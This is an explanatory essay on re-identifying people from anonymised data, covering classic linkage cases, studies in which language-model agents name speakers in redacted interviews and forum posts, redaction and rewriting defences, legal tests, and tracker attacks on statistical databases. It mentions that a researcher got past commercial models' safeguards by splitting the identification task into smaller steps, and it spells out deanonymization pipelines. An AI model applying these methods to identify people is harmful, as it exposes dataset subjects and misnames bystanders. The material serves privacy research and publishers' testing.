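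The most famous case of re-identification relied heavily on an outside source that included names. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. In 1997 Sweeney compared the list with hospital data that had the names removed and found the records of William Weld, a former governor of the state. Weld confirmed that they were his.

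Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, argued in 2012 that the voter list alone could not have proved which hospital record was Weld's. Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents, and close to half were not on the list. Any of them might have shared Weld's details. Hayes explains the objection that only a "perfect population register" can prove that a combination of details is unique. Barth-Jones thought Weld was identifiable mainly because the press had reported his stay in hospital.

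Sweeney counted 365,000 possible combinations of Cambridge's 5 ZIP codes, 2 sexes and a century of birth dates. If 45,000 unlisted residents were spread randomly across these combinations, the chance that at least one shared Weld's was about 12%. The real chance was probably higher, since few people live to 100. So the match was unproven, as Barth-Jones said, but it was probably correct. Whether that is enough depends on how the match is used. Hayes points out that a doubtful match should never be used to convict anyone, but that even a tentative one breaks a promise of confidentiality to a patient.

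A later experiment measured the gap between uniqueness and identification. Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project publish their DNA and any personal details they choose, and 579 of them had given a ZIP code, birth date and sex. Hayes reports that Sweeney's team matched 130 of them (22%) to a single entry in voter lists and that the project confirmed at least 121 of the names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) puts the total named at 241 (42%) when other public records were also used. Both figures are well below the 63% who would be unique by Golle's calculation. In response, Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* called the work important but said it did not indict de-identification in general.

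The critics' broadest evidence is a review of actual attacks, *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). It screened more than 1,500 articles and found fourteen attacks in which someone had actually re-identified people. On average they succeeded on 26% of records, but most were small, and the confidence interval ran from about 5% to 48%. Only two of the fourteen targeted data de-identified to an accepted standard. One of these was on health data and succeeded on 0.013% of records, or about 1 in 7,700.

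That figure suggests that careful de-identification works, but it is a single result. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge de-identification methods. Published attacks may also be a poor sample of real ones, because researchers and editors have little interest in failed attacks, and someone who succeeds for a bad purpose has good reason to keep quiet. El Emam and colleagues also repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. They had a stake in the question, since all of them did consulting work on de-identification. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, which they had not disclosed in the review.

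El Emam and colleagues' reasoning about risk is useful whatever one thinks of the evidence. The chance that a record is re-identified is the product of two others:

P(re-identified) = P(someone tries) × P(success if they try).

Uniqueness studies help estimate only the second factor. The first depends largely on how much effort an attack takes, and for a long time attacks took skill and many hours of work. A publisher can also lower both factors by controlling access, which is not possible once anyone can download the text. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a secure environment for approved researchers can stop them from bringing in a second dataset with names.

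### What language models changed

The older methods needed tables. Narayanan and Shmatikov's program could compare films, stars and dates, but not a forum user's scattered remarks about a former employer, a home town and an unusual hobby. A skilled investigator could use such remarks, though only for a target worth hours of effort. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had language models do this work in four stages:

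1. Extract: a model reads a person's posts and summarises the details that could help identify them.
2. Search: software converts each summary into a list of numbers, such that similar summaries get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
3. Reason: a model compares the candidates on the shortlist and chooses the best match or none.
4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match and discards the doubtful ones. A stricter threshold raises precision but lowers recall.

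In the main test, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. They knew the right answers because these users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. At 99% precision, an adapted Netflix method found 0.1% of the matches. The search stage alone found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%.

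The 0.1% figure needs care because the Netflix method ranked the right account first in 5.1% of cases but could not separate good matches from bad ones, and it was run on 332 yes-or-no attributes such as employers and programming languages. It remains strong on the kind of data it was designed for. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran it on samples of 1,000 Netflix subscribers, with noise added to the ratings and dates. With eight known ratings, the old method found at least 98.3% of the subscribers and the language model GPT-5 found 99.0%. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2%, the old method found 56.0% to 60.2%, and another language model, Claude 4.5, found 53.3%. So language models added little where the data were structured and plentiful. Their main advantage is that they can handle free text and don't need a matching rule designed for each new source.

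In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search an edited summary of each of 338 Hacker News users and asked it to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, for a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easy targets. They had published links to their LinkedIn pages, so they were not trying to hide their identities, and they probably revealed more in their posts than people who are. The summaries also kept employers, universities and the names of acquaintances.

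Results were weaker on less revealing material. The agent found 9 of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, many of whom wrote about software in general terms. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums by the films they discussed. At 90% precision, the share of users the system found rose from 3.1% of those with one film in common between the two sets of posts to 48.1% of those with ten or more.

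Only one dataset in these studies had been redacted before its release and came from people whose identities the researchers did not know. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 125 interviews in which an AI system asked scientists how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 interviews that mentioned published work and used a language model with web search to look for the publications. Li confirmed matches for six interviews. Some of the matched publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

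These scientists were identifiable from the description of their work, specifically an unusual method, the order of the steps, and the make-up of the team. Lists of personal data don't usually include such details. In several interviews, the scientists revealed them one at a time in answer to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. Li told Anthropic about the problem within a day of the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

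Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists from the same interviews, though nobody knows whether they were the same six. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews and judged nine of their matches correct. The three results range from about 5% to 7% of all 125 scientists. This range is a better guide to ordinary redacted text than the 67% from Hacker News, although scientists are unusually easy to look up because they publish under their own names. None of the teams could check its matches against a list of the participants.

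Ko and colleagues also studied the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names, a well-known failure of anonymization. After excluding people who had searched for their own names, they chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web search named 10 of the 40 people, and the researchers confirmed each name against public evidence. They had picked promising histories from about 1.6 million, so the result doesn't imply that a quarter of AOL users were identifiable. But it does show that a file published two decades ago has become more revealing, even though nobody changed it. Li expects the interviews to become more revealing too as the scientists publish more papers and models improve.

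A reader may identify someone without intending to. In another of Ko and colleagues' experiments, a model received two small tables that had exactly one person in common. Only one table included names or customer numbers. When the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's average linkage rate from 77% to 7%, and it completed the task slightly less often. When the user asked for a specific person, the same instruction cut linkage from 98% to 3%, but Claude 4.5 then completed fewer than half of the tasks.

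A publisher cannot rely on such instructions, because the reader chooses the model and the wording. Li got past the safeguards in commercial models by breaking the task into smaller steps. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block this kind of use, since summarising a profile and ranking candidates are everyday tasks.

### When most searches have no right answer

All 987 people in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account to find. Outside a test, most of the people someone searches for may have none, and every name the system then produces is wrong. Let *π* be the share of targets who have a true match. Lermen and colleagues give the precision as

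precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *T* is the share of matchable targets the system gets right, *M* is the share it gets wrong, and *F* is the share of unmatchable targets for whom it still produces a name. Suppose *T* is 45%, *M* is 0.5% and *F* is 1%. If everyone has a match, 99% of the names are right. If only one target in a hundred does, the precision drops to 31%, even though the system has not changed.

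An attacker can respond by keeping only the most confident matches. In a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system could still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. The estimate is a large extrapolation. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly name only about one unmatchable user in a million, and the test included 5,000 such users, too few to establish an error rate that low even if the system made no errors.

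A wrong match also harms the person it misidentifies. An employer who attributes a stranger's medical history to a job applicant may never discover the mistake. Low matching precision therefore protects the people in a dataset less than it seems to, and it puts people who were never in the dataset at risk.

### Why no useful release is safe from every reader

Readers' knowledge is hard to estimate, and a publisher cannot avoid the problem by making a release that is safe whatever readers know. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Preventing Disclosure in Statistical Databases* that such a release would teach readers nothing.

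In their example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is a secret, and a statistical agency publishes the average height of women by nationality. A reader knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which reveals little without the average. If the published average is 5 feet 6 inches, the reader can work out that Gross is 5 feet 4.

The general proof works much like the two-share example. A useful release tells readers something they could not have predicted. Let *r* be one unpredictable bit of it, and let *s* be a secret bit about some person. A reader whose auxiliary information is *r* XOR *s* already holds one share of *s* and gets the other, *r*, when the agency publishes the release. Dwork and Naor use the same idea for releases that contain random noise, though the proof needs further steps.

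The theorem shows that a dangerous piece of auxiliary information always exists, but not that any actual reader has it. Few readers would hold a secret already combined with an unpublished statistic. Publishers therefore still need evidence about what readers can find, like the evidence that Golle, Li, and Lermen and colleagues collected. But publishers cannot guarantee that nobody could ever learn anything about a person from a release.

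In this example, Gross need not have taken part in the survey. Deleting Gross's record would not have protected the secret, because the average would have been almost the same without it. Dwork and Naor concluded that a publisher should promise only that a reader learns nearly the same things whether or not any one person's record is included. That promise is the basis of differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to the answers from a database.

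## Redacting a document and testing what remains

Publishers have to release case notes, court rulings and interviews even when they cannot protect them against every possible reader. They can redact each document and then measure how much a capable reader still learns from it, but often they measure only how well the software found the items it was set to remove.

### The usual procedure

Redaction software usually starts with named-entity recognition, which labels the words that name a person, place, organisation or date. Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) describe this as the first pass in many anonymisation systems in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization*. The software then masks each labelled span with a black bar or a placeholder such as [PERSON], or replaces it with an invented value. To score the result, someone marks every identifier in a sample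 of documents by hand and calculates the software's recall.

An invented medical letter contains the sentence "Dr Keller saw the patient in Basel on 3 May, two days after he fell from the stage while directing the opening night of an opera." Redaction software turns this into "[PERSON] saw the patient in [PLACE] on [DATE], two days after he fell from the stage while directing the opening night of an opera." The software caught all three identifiers, so its recall is 100%, but anyone who finds a news report of the accident can name the patient.

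### Two legal tests

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records, after which its Privacy Rule no longer restricts their use. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* summarises both. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert uses statistical or scientific methods to conclude that the risk of identification is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

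- names
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- every part of a date except the year, and any age over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses
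- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

Safe Harbor's list works well for tables but much less well for prose. Golle calculated that sex, year of birth and a full ZIP code uniquely identify only 0.2% of Americans, and Safe Harbor makes the location even less precise. In the opera sentence, a hospital working through the named categories would remove the city and the date but leave the accident.

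Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient, alone or in combination with other information. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) defines this as clear and direct knowledge. One of its examples is a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. A hospital whose staff remembered the press reports of the opera accident would be in a similar position.

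The condition therefore covers aggregation only when the hospital already knows about it, and it does not require anyone to check for it. HHS also advises that being aware of published re-identification methods is not, by itself, actual knowledge that someone would use them on the data. According to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*, the department accepts that some risk remains even when a hospital applies either method properly.

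The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends testing anonymisation by trying to identify people. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* calls a "motivated intruder" test a good starting point. According to *Data anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm Boyes Turner, the tester should assume that the intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and investigates, for example by questioning people who know the individual. Such an intruder would probably identify the opera director.

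The result of the test depends on what a reasonably competent person can do at the time. The ICO tells organisations to consider risks that are reasonably likely, ignore purely hypothetical ones, and review their decisions regularly. A document that passed in 2020 might fail today because, with language models, such searches now take little time and money.

### Why catching every identifier is not enough

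Computing a recall score requires someone to mark where each secret begins and ends. Brown and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for most private information, because "secrets have no borders". Their largest example is the Panama Papers, leaked files about shell companies that more than 300 journalists discussed for over a year before publishing. To hide that investigation, a redactor would have to find every email in which the journalists alluded to it, including those that named no company or source.

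The context that makes a sentence revealing may also lie outside the document, where neither the software nor a human reviewer can see it. Redaction itself changes the context of the remaining text. For example, if an employer blanks out one line in a list of staff on leave, colleagues may guess whose name is missing.

Brown and colleagues conclude that a redactor may have to choose between leaving too much in and deleting almost everything. But they argue from examples and do not measure how much redacted text still reveals.

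### What three known facts can unlock

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, did measure it. Their attacker knows three facts about someone, has a redacted dataset that includes the person's record, and wants to learn the rest. The test has four steps:

1. A language model splits each original record into single claims, such as "the patient smokes".
2. The researchers pick three claims at random and paraphrase them, because an acquaintance would not know the record's exact wording.
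3. For each of the three, search software finds the redacted claim closest in meaning. The attacker links the person to the record with the most matches.
4. A language model compares the linked record with the original and scores, claim by claim, how much of the original the attacker can still infer.

Xin and colleagues ran this on conversations with ChatGPT and on patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams. For the patient descriptions, they also measured how useful the redacted text was by having a language model answer the exam questions from it.

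| Treatment of the patient descriptions | Information still inferable | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's commercial Azure redaction tool | 74% | 67% |
| One rewrite by GPT-4o, then a paraphrase | 67% | 67% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic descriptions | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic descriptions with differential privacy | 10% | 42% |
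| Description deleted | not tested | 44% |

The Azure tool lowered the inferable share only from 85% to 74%. (The 85% for untreated text is below 100% partly because the attacker sometimes linked the wrong record.) The attacker's three facts alone revealed about 20% of a record, so most of the 74% came from the redacted text.

The 74% is a share of each record's content, not of patients identified. Exam questions describe invented patients and contain few names or addresses, so the tool had little to remove. Starting with three true facts from the record itself also made the attacker's task easier. But Xin and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on leakage, since a better attacker could infer more.

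A score based on shared wording would have hidden the problem. On that measure, the Azure output was 73% private, only two points above the 71% for the untouched records. The paraphrased facts shared few words with the right record, so the word-matching software often failed to link them, though a reader who understands paraphrase could do so easily.

Differential privacy gave by far the strongest protection, but the model scored lower on the exam with the resulting descriptions (42%) than with no description at all (44%), even at the weakest noise setting that Xin and colleagues report. One synthetic record described a man's physical examination as showing no abnormalities and then listed several. Xin and colleagues generated the text with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a stronger generator might lose less information.

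### Naming people from redacted interviews

Xin and colleagues' attacker already knew whose record to look for. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested attackers who start with a redacted interview and try to identify the speaker, much as Lermen and colleagues did with forum accounts. They first tried all 1,250 interviews in the Anthropic dataset, including those with people outside science. They accepted a match only if repeated runs consistently returned the same person, which left 43 matches (3.4%). In the first pass, 60 of the 124 confident answers identified no one, because the model had found only the published dataset.

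Like the earlier teams, Wen and Li could not check these matches, so they created interviews for which they knew the correct matches. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work, and had linked to web pages about themselves. One language model extracted facts from those pages, and another used them to write an interview in which each person answers eight questions about using AI at work.

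Reviewers removed all personal names, along with details such as the title of a book the speaker had written or a company they had founded. Thirty volunteers tried to tell these interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li then told 15 configurations of language models to identify each interviewee. Most could run up to ten web searches, and the researchers blocked results from r/IAmA. The five best configurations correctly identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviewees. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% using only what they had learned in training, which taking down a web page would not remove.

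Many of the names were wrong, but the models' confidence ratings helped identify the correct ones. Among the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all names were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that a model had rated as high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct.

Occupation also affected how often people were identified. On average, a configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's institution, field and publications are listed in public indexes and together identify one person, whereas many actors share the credits for one film.

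#### Testing the protections

Wen and Li tested protections on 143 of the interviews with 12 of the configurations. The "best single model" column gives the highest score any one configuration reached.

| Protection | Mean identified | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking with Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Entity masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% |
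| Redacting spans chosen from observed attacks | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Planting false details | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instructing the model to protect privacy | 21.6% | 58.0% |

Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters. Reviewers had already removed the direct identifiers, and much of the remaining evidence was in combinations of ordinary phrases, such as a job, a project and a length of time, which Presidio has no category for.

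The mean also understates the risk because it includes weak models such as GPT-4.1 Mini without web search, which identified 5.6% of the masked interviews. An attacker can choose a better model, such as Kimi K3, which identified 122 of the 143 (85.3%), so at least that share remained identifiable after masking.

Wen and Li used observed attacks to choose which spans to redact. They gave a language model the attackers' search queries, search results and, where available, reasoning, and had it mark the phrases that had revealed each person's identity. They then trained a small model to mark similar phrases in new interviews. Redacting those phrases removed 2.64% of the characters, about six times as much as masking changed, so part of the improvement may come from deleting more text.

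To create the false details, a language model replaced facts in each interview with plausible wrong ones of the same type. This stopped every attacker on 44 interviews, but at least one model still identified the interviewee in the other 99 (69%). Some models treated a detail that did not fit as a transcription error and kept the candidate whom the other details supported. Misleading a model can also harm someone else. In the main experiment, when the right name was in the search results but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

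#### Why withholding the name came too late

The privacy instruction produced the lowest mean identification rate, but results varied widely across models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody, while GPT-5 Mini at its lowest setting identified 58.0% of people. Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction (47.6%) than without it (42.7%).

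A search-enabled model may have to look for a person before it can decide whether to name them, and by then the search results may contain the name. The 12 configurations each attempted all 143 interviews once, and the models named nobody in 989 of the 1,716 attempts. In 37% of those 989, the person's name had already appeared in the search results. One model ran eight searches, two of which included the person's real name, and then returned an empty list.

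Models that withheld the name often revealed other details about the person. In 58% of the same 989 attempts, the answer still gave details such as the person's occupation, institution and research area. One answer withheld a biochemical engineer's name but gave the engineer's two institutions and unusual job title, which are enough for anyone to identify the engineer with a search.

#### Limits of the sample

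Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those that at least one of the 12 configurations had already identified, and spread the sample evenly between hard and easy cases. The sample therefore shows how well a protection works on people who are identifiable to begin with, and the 75.1% does not estimate the risk to an ordinary interviewee.

The people in the full set of 822 are also unusually easy to identify. All had published personal details under their own names, and more than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. The facts in each interview came from public web pages, so a search engine had a good chance of finding them. The writing model was also instructed to include as many facts as it naturally could, which a real interviewee has no reason to do. The 3.4% from the real interviews is closer to an everyday rate, although it counts only people whom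 the researchers' own models found repeatedly.

The ranking of the protections is more informative than the percentages because every protection was tested on the same interviews against the same attackers. But the difference between 35.1% and 34.2% is too small to justify choosing false details over redaction.

### Masks, substitutes, vaguer wording and rewriting

A redactor who has found a revealing detail must decide what to put in its place.

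Placeholders show readers that something is missing, but they remove information that readers may need. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to predict credit downgrades over the next year from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. It predicted better from the original transcripts than from masked ones. In their example, a company announces 10,000 layoffs, which suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful management at a profitable technology company. With the name and the number masked, the two announcements read the same. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that models can often identify the company in a masked text, so masking may remove useful information without hiding much.

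Realistic substitutes keep the text readable. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) presents a tool that replaces personal details in a user's question with invented ones before sending it to a language model, then restores the real ones in the reply. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, questions with substitutes scored 94.85%, compared with 81.59% for those with placeholders. When asked to recover the hidden values from 100 questions, a language model recovered none of those replaced by substitutes and 1.53% of those replaced by placeholders. A real name that the software missed is also harder to spot among invented names than among placeholders.

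But Jathanna tested only whether an attacker could recover the hidden values. Changing Dr Keller to Dr Huber and Basel to Lucerne would do equally well on that test, but readers could still identify the opera director from the accident. Changing facts as well as names gives more protection, as Wen and Li's false details did, but readers then cannot tell which facts to trust, and a false occupation in a medical record could spoil a study of workplace injuries.

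Generalising replaces a detail with a true but vaguer one, for example "a man who works in the arts fell at work". The injury study could still use this, and it fits far more people. Paraphrasing protects less because it can keep every fact even when it changes every word. "He tumbled off the stage while in charge of an opera premiere" identifies the director just as well as the original sentence.

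When generalising a text, it is hard to know which details to blur. In *Large Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab and others use a simulated attacker to find them. They prompt a language model to infer personal attributes from the text, then to rewrite the details that revealed them, and repeat the process. In Xin and colleagues' test, three rounds reduced the inferable information to 47%, compared with 74% after the Azure tool. However, the attacker looks for only eight attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. The process isn't designed to blur other details, such as an unusual accident or a rare laboratory method.

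*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) extended the method with a system called AURA. A model with web search first looks for other details that could identify this particular speaker and adds them to the eight attributes. AURA then rewrites the text repeatedly, stopping when the simulated attacker can infer nothing more or after a set number of rounds, and marks every phrase that changed. It returns to the original text and writes several sets of replacements for those phrases only. Finally, it picks the set that reveals the least or, if sets tie, the one that loses the least information.

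Li and colleagues tested AURA and several alternatives on 53 real interviews from the Anthropic dataset whose speakers an earlier attack had identified. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers again. To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each speaker's background with things the speaker had said, and counted how many pairs a model could still recover.

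| Method | Identified, of 53 (range across three attackers) | Paired facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio masking | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and others' method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only (GPT-4.1) | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
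| Word-by-word differential privacy, most noise | 0 | 0.0% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, least noise | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The detailed instructions for a single rewrite, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, left twice as many people identifiable as the brief instructions did. AURA's privacy advantage came from searching for details specific to each interview. When it used only the eight attributes, it protected people about as well as Staab and others' method and kept slightly more information.

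The numbers are small, and a fresh attack might miss some of the 53 people even in unedited text, so every method may look a little better than it is. After Presidio masking, GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 people but GPT-5.1 identified 26, so a publisher who had tested only with GPT-5.1 would have underestimated the risk by about a third. Li and colleagues therefore advise testing with several attackers before a release, but they don't guarantee that the text will withstand future ones.

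### Swiss court rulings

Careful anonymisation can withstand attempts to re-identify people. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court publishes its rulings without the parties' names. *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that combines software with human experts. For *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus gave language models 7,673 of the court's rulings from 2019 and asked who the people were. The court, which knew the answers, offered to check the plausible guesses. Two of the models identified the same person, and no model identified anyone else.

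The models could often name people when they had the necessary background information. Given the opening of a Wikipedia biography with the name masked, GPT-4 produced at least part of the right name 71% of the time. Most people in court rulings have no Wikipedia page and little press coverage, so a model had much less information to connect. Deußer and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the current risk is low for well-anonymised rulings.

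The result of 1 in 7,673 is weaker evidence than it appears. Nyffenegger and colleagues tried GPT-4, their strongest model, on only 50 of the rulings, and it answered that the person was not in the text, possibly because of its safety training. None of the models could search the web during this test.

The researchers also assembled seven rulings that they had linked to news reports by hand. Without the reports, the models identified none of the seven people. When software supplied relevant passages from the articles, GPT-4 identified five. Usually no single article was enough, because each mentioned different facts about the person. The seven rulings were hard to find, which suggests that few have enough press coverage for this. But an agent that can search the web now finds the articles itself, which the researchers had to do for GPT-4.

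Companies in Swiss rulings were much easier to identify. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, researchers at the University of Zurich combined court decisions with records from the Federal Office of Public Health. In less than an hour, they identified the drug companies and medicines in 84% of the judgments they examined. Unlike most private litigants, drug makers leave detailed public records under their own names. How safe a redacted ruling is therefore depends on who is in it as well as on how well the court redacted it.

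Excessive caution does harm too. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that German courts published barely 1% of their rulings in 2021, perhaps partly because they feared liability for poor anonymisation. Test results like the Swiss ones could give courts a reason to publish more.

### A test procedure

A publisher holds the original documents and can therefore check every guess. The following procedure combines the methods of these studies.

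1. **State what a reader must not learn.** It might be a patient's name, or the diagnosis of a patient whose name the reader already knows. The first calls for step 4 and the second for step 5.
2. **Remove the listed identifiers.** Have a person check a sample, and count the share of documents with at least one miss as well as the share of spans.
3. **Choose two sets of documents.** A random sample gives an overall rate. A second set, picked for rare jobs, publicised events or published work, shows how bad the worst cases are.
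4. **Try to name people.** Give the redacted text to several models, at least one of them with web search, and repeat each attempt. A model that finds someone in 30% of runs will probably miss that person in a single run, but it has a 76% chance of success in four independent runs. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling (2025)* proposes another check, in which a model tries to fill the masked spans back in.
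5. **Try to learn facts about a known person.** Give the attacker three paraphrased facts and score the rest of the record claim by claim, as Xin and colleagues did. Repeat the test with the three facts alone and with the unredacted record, to see how much the release adds and how much the redaction prevents.
6. **Read the search logs.** Count a person as exposed if the attacker's search results contained the right name, even if the final answer withheld it. Count wrong names separately.
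7. **Edit the phrases that the attackers used.** Generalise them where possible and delete them otherwise. Then run the intended analysis on the original and edited versions to see what the edits cost.
8. **Test again.** Use new documents and at least one model that played no part in the editing. Record the models, the date and the results, and repeat the test when better models or new public sources appear.

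Running the test can leak the documents. Jathanna points out that text sent to an outside provider can remain on its servers, where a breach or a subpoena may expose it. Web searches also pass details to a search company. A publisher can run a downloadable model on its own machines for most of the work and limit web searches to documents it would be willing to release.

Finding no failures means little if the sample is small. If a share *p* of the documents would fail the test, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 53 documents, that chance is still 5% when *p* is 5.5%, so the test cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in eighteen. With 300 documents and no failures, the publisher can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In a release of 5,000 documents, that could still leave almost 50 people whom the same attackers could identify.

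## Answering repeated questions from protected records

An organisation can keep its records private and answer only questions about groups of people, as personnel departments and census offices do with totals, averages and counts. But Denning and Schlorer warn in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that harmless-looking statistics contain "small vestiges" of the records behind them, and that someone with enough statistics can infer information about an individual.

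Suppose ten people work in a branch office. The personnel system reports that their salaries total 500,000 and that the salaries of the nine outside the legal department total 430,000. Neither total reveals anyone's salary, but subtracting one from the other shows that the office's only lawyer earns 70,000.

The obvious defence, a minimum group size, doesn't stop the subtraction. If the system refuses questions about fewer than two people, a user can't ask for the legal department's total directly but can still subtract the total for nine people from the total for ten. The designer can block this by also refusing questions about groups that leave out fewer than two people. In an office of ten, the system would then answer only questions about groups of two to eight.

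### The tracker

That rule fails too, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker*. Their example is a university college with 12 people, whose system answers only about groups of 2 to 10. A questioner knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor, and wants to know Dodd's salary. The system refuses to give the total for female computer science professors because there is only one, so the questioner asks for two other totals:

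- All women: 5 people, earning $90,000.
- All women except computer science professors: 4 people, earning $75,000.

The difference in group size confirms that only Dodd fits the description, and the difference in pay shows that Dodd earns $15,000. The second group is called a tracker. Denning and colleagues credit the idea to Schlörer, whose version needed a new tracker for each target.

They then found a general tracker, which works for every target. If the database holds *n* people and the minimum group size is *k*, any group *T* of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people will do. Let *C* be a group too small for the system to discuss, and let *q*(*X*) be the total for group *X*. Then

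*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(not *T*).

The first two terms count everyone once and the members of *C* a second time. Subtracting the last two removes everyone once and leaves *C*. In the college, *T* can be the seven men, which gives 119,000 + 90,000 − 104,000 − 90,000 = 15,000. The four groups have 8, 5, 7 and 5 members, so the system answers all four questions.

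Raising the minimum, *k*, does not help much. A general tracker can exist until *k* exceeds a quarter of the database, and a method using two trackers can work until *k* exceeds a third. With a minimum that high, the system answers only questions about groups containing between one third and two thirds of the people in the database, which is useless for most research. Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Schlörer's finding that, if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers. They concluded that a database cannot offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics about any group a user chooses.

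### Checking each question against past answers

One response is to restrict which questions a user may combine. Ordinary access controls cannot do this because they have "no notion of a history of information already given out" (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, *Secure Databases*, 1979).

Query auditing adds that history by recording every answer and checking each new question against the record before answering. For salary totals, each answer is an equation whose unknowns are the individual salaries, and the system checks whether the new equation and the old ones together would determine anyone's salary. In the branch office, an auditor that had given the total for all ten people would refuse the total for the nine.

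The auditor's record of answered questions has to cover all users together, since two colleagues could ask one question each and compare answers. One person's questions can therefore cause the auditor to refuse questions that someone else needs answered. The auditor also cannot account for what users know from other sources. If it releases the combined salary of two people, either of them can subtract their own salary and learn the other's.

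A refusal can reveal a secret. Suppose the system has reported that the largest of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* is 9, and a user then asks for the larger of *a* and *b*. If that is 9, the answer reveals only that *c* is at most 9, so the auditor gives it. If it is less than 9, the answer would prove that *c* is 9, so the auditor refuses. A user who knows this rule can conclude from a refusal that *c* is 9.

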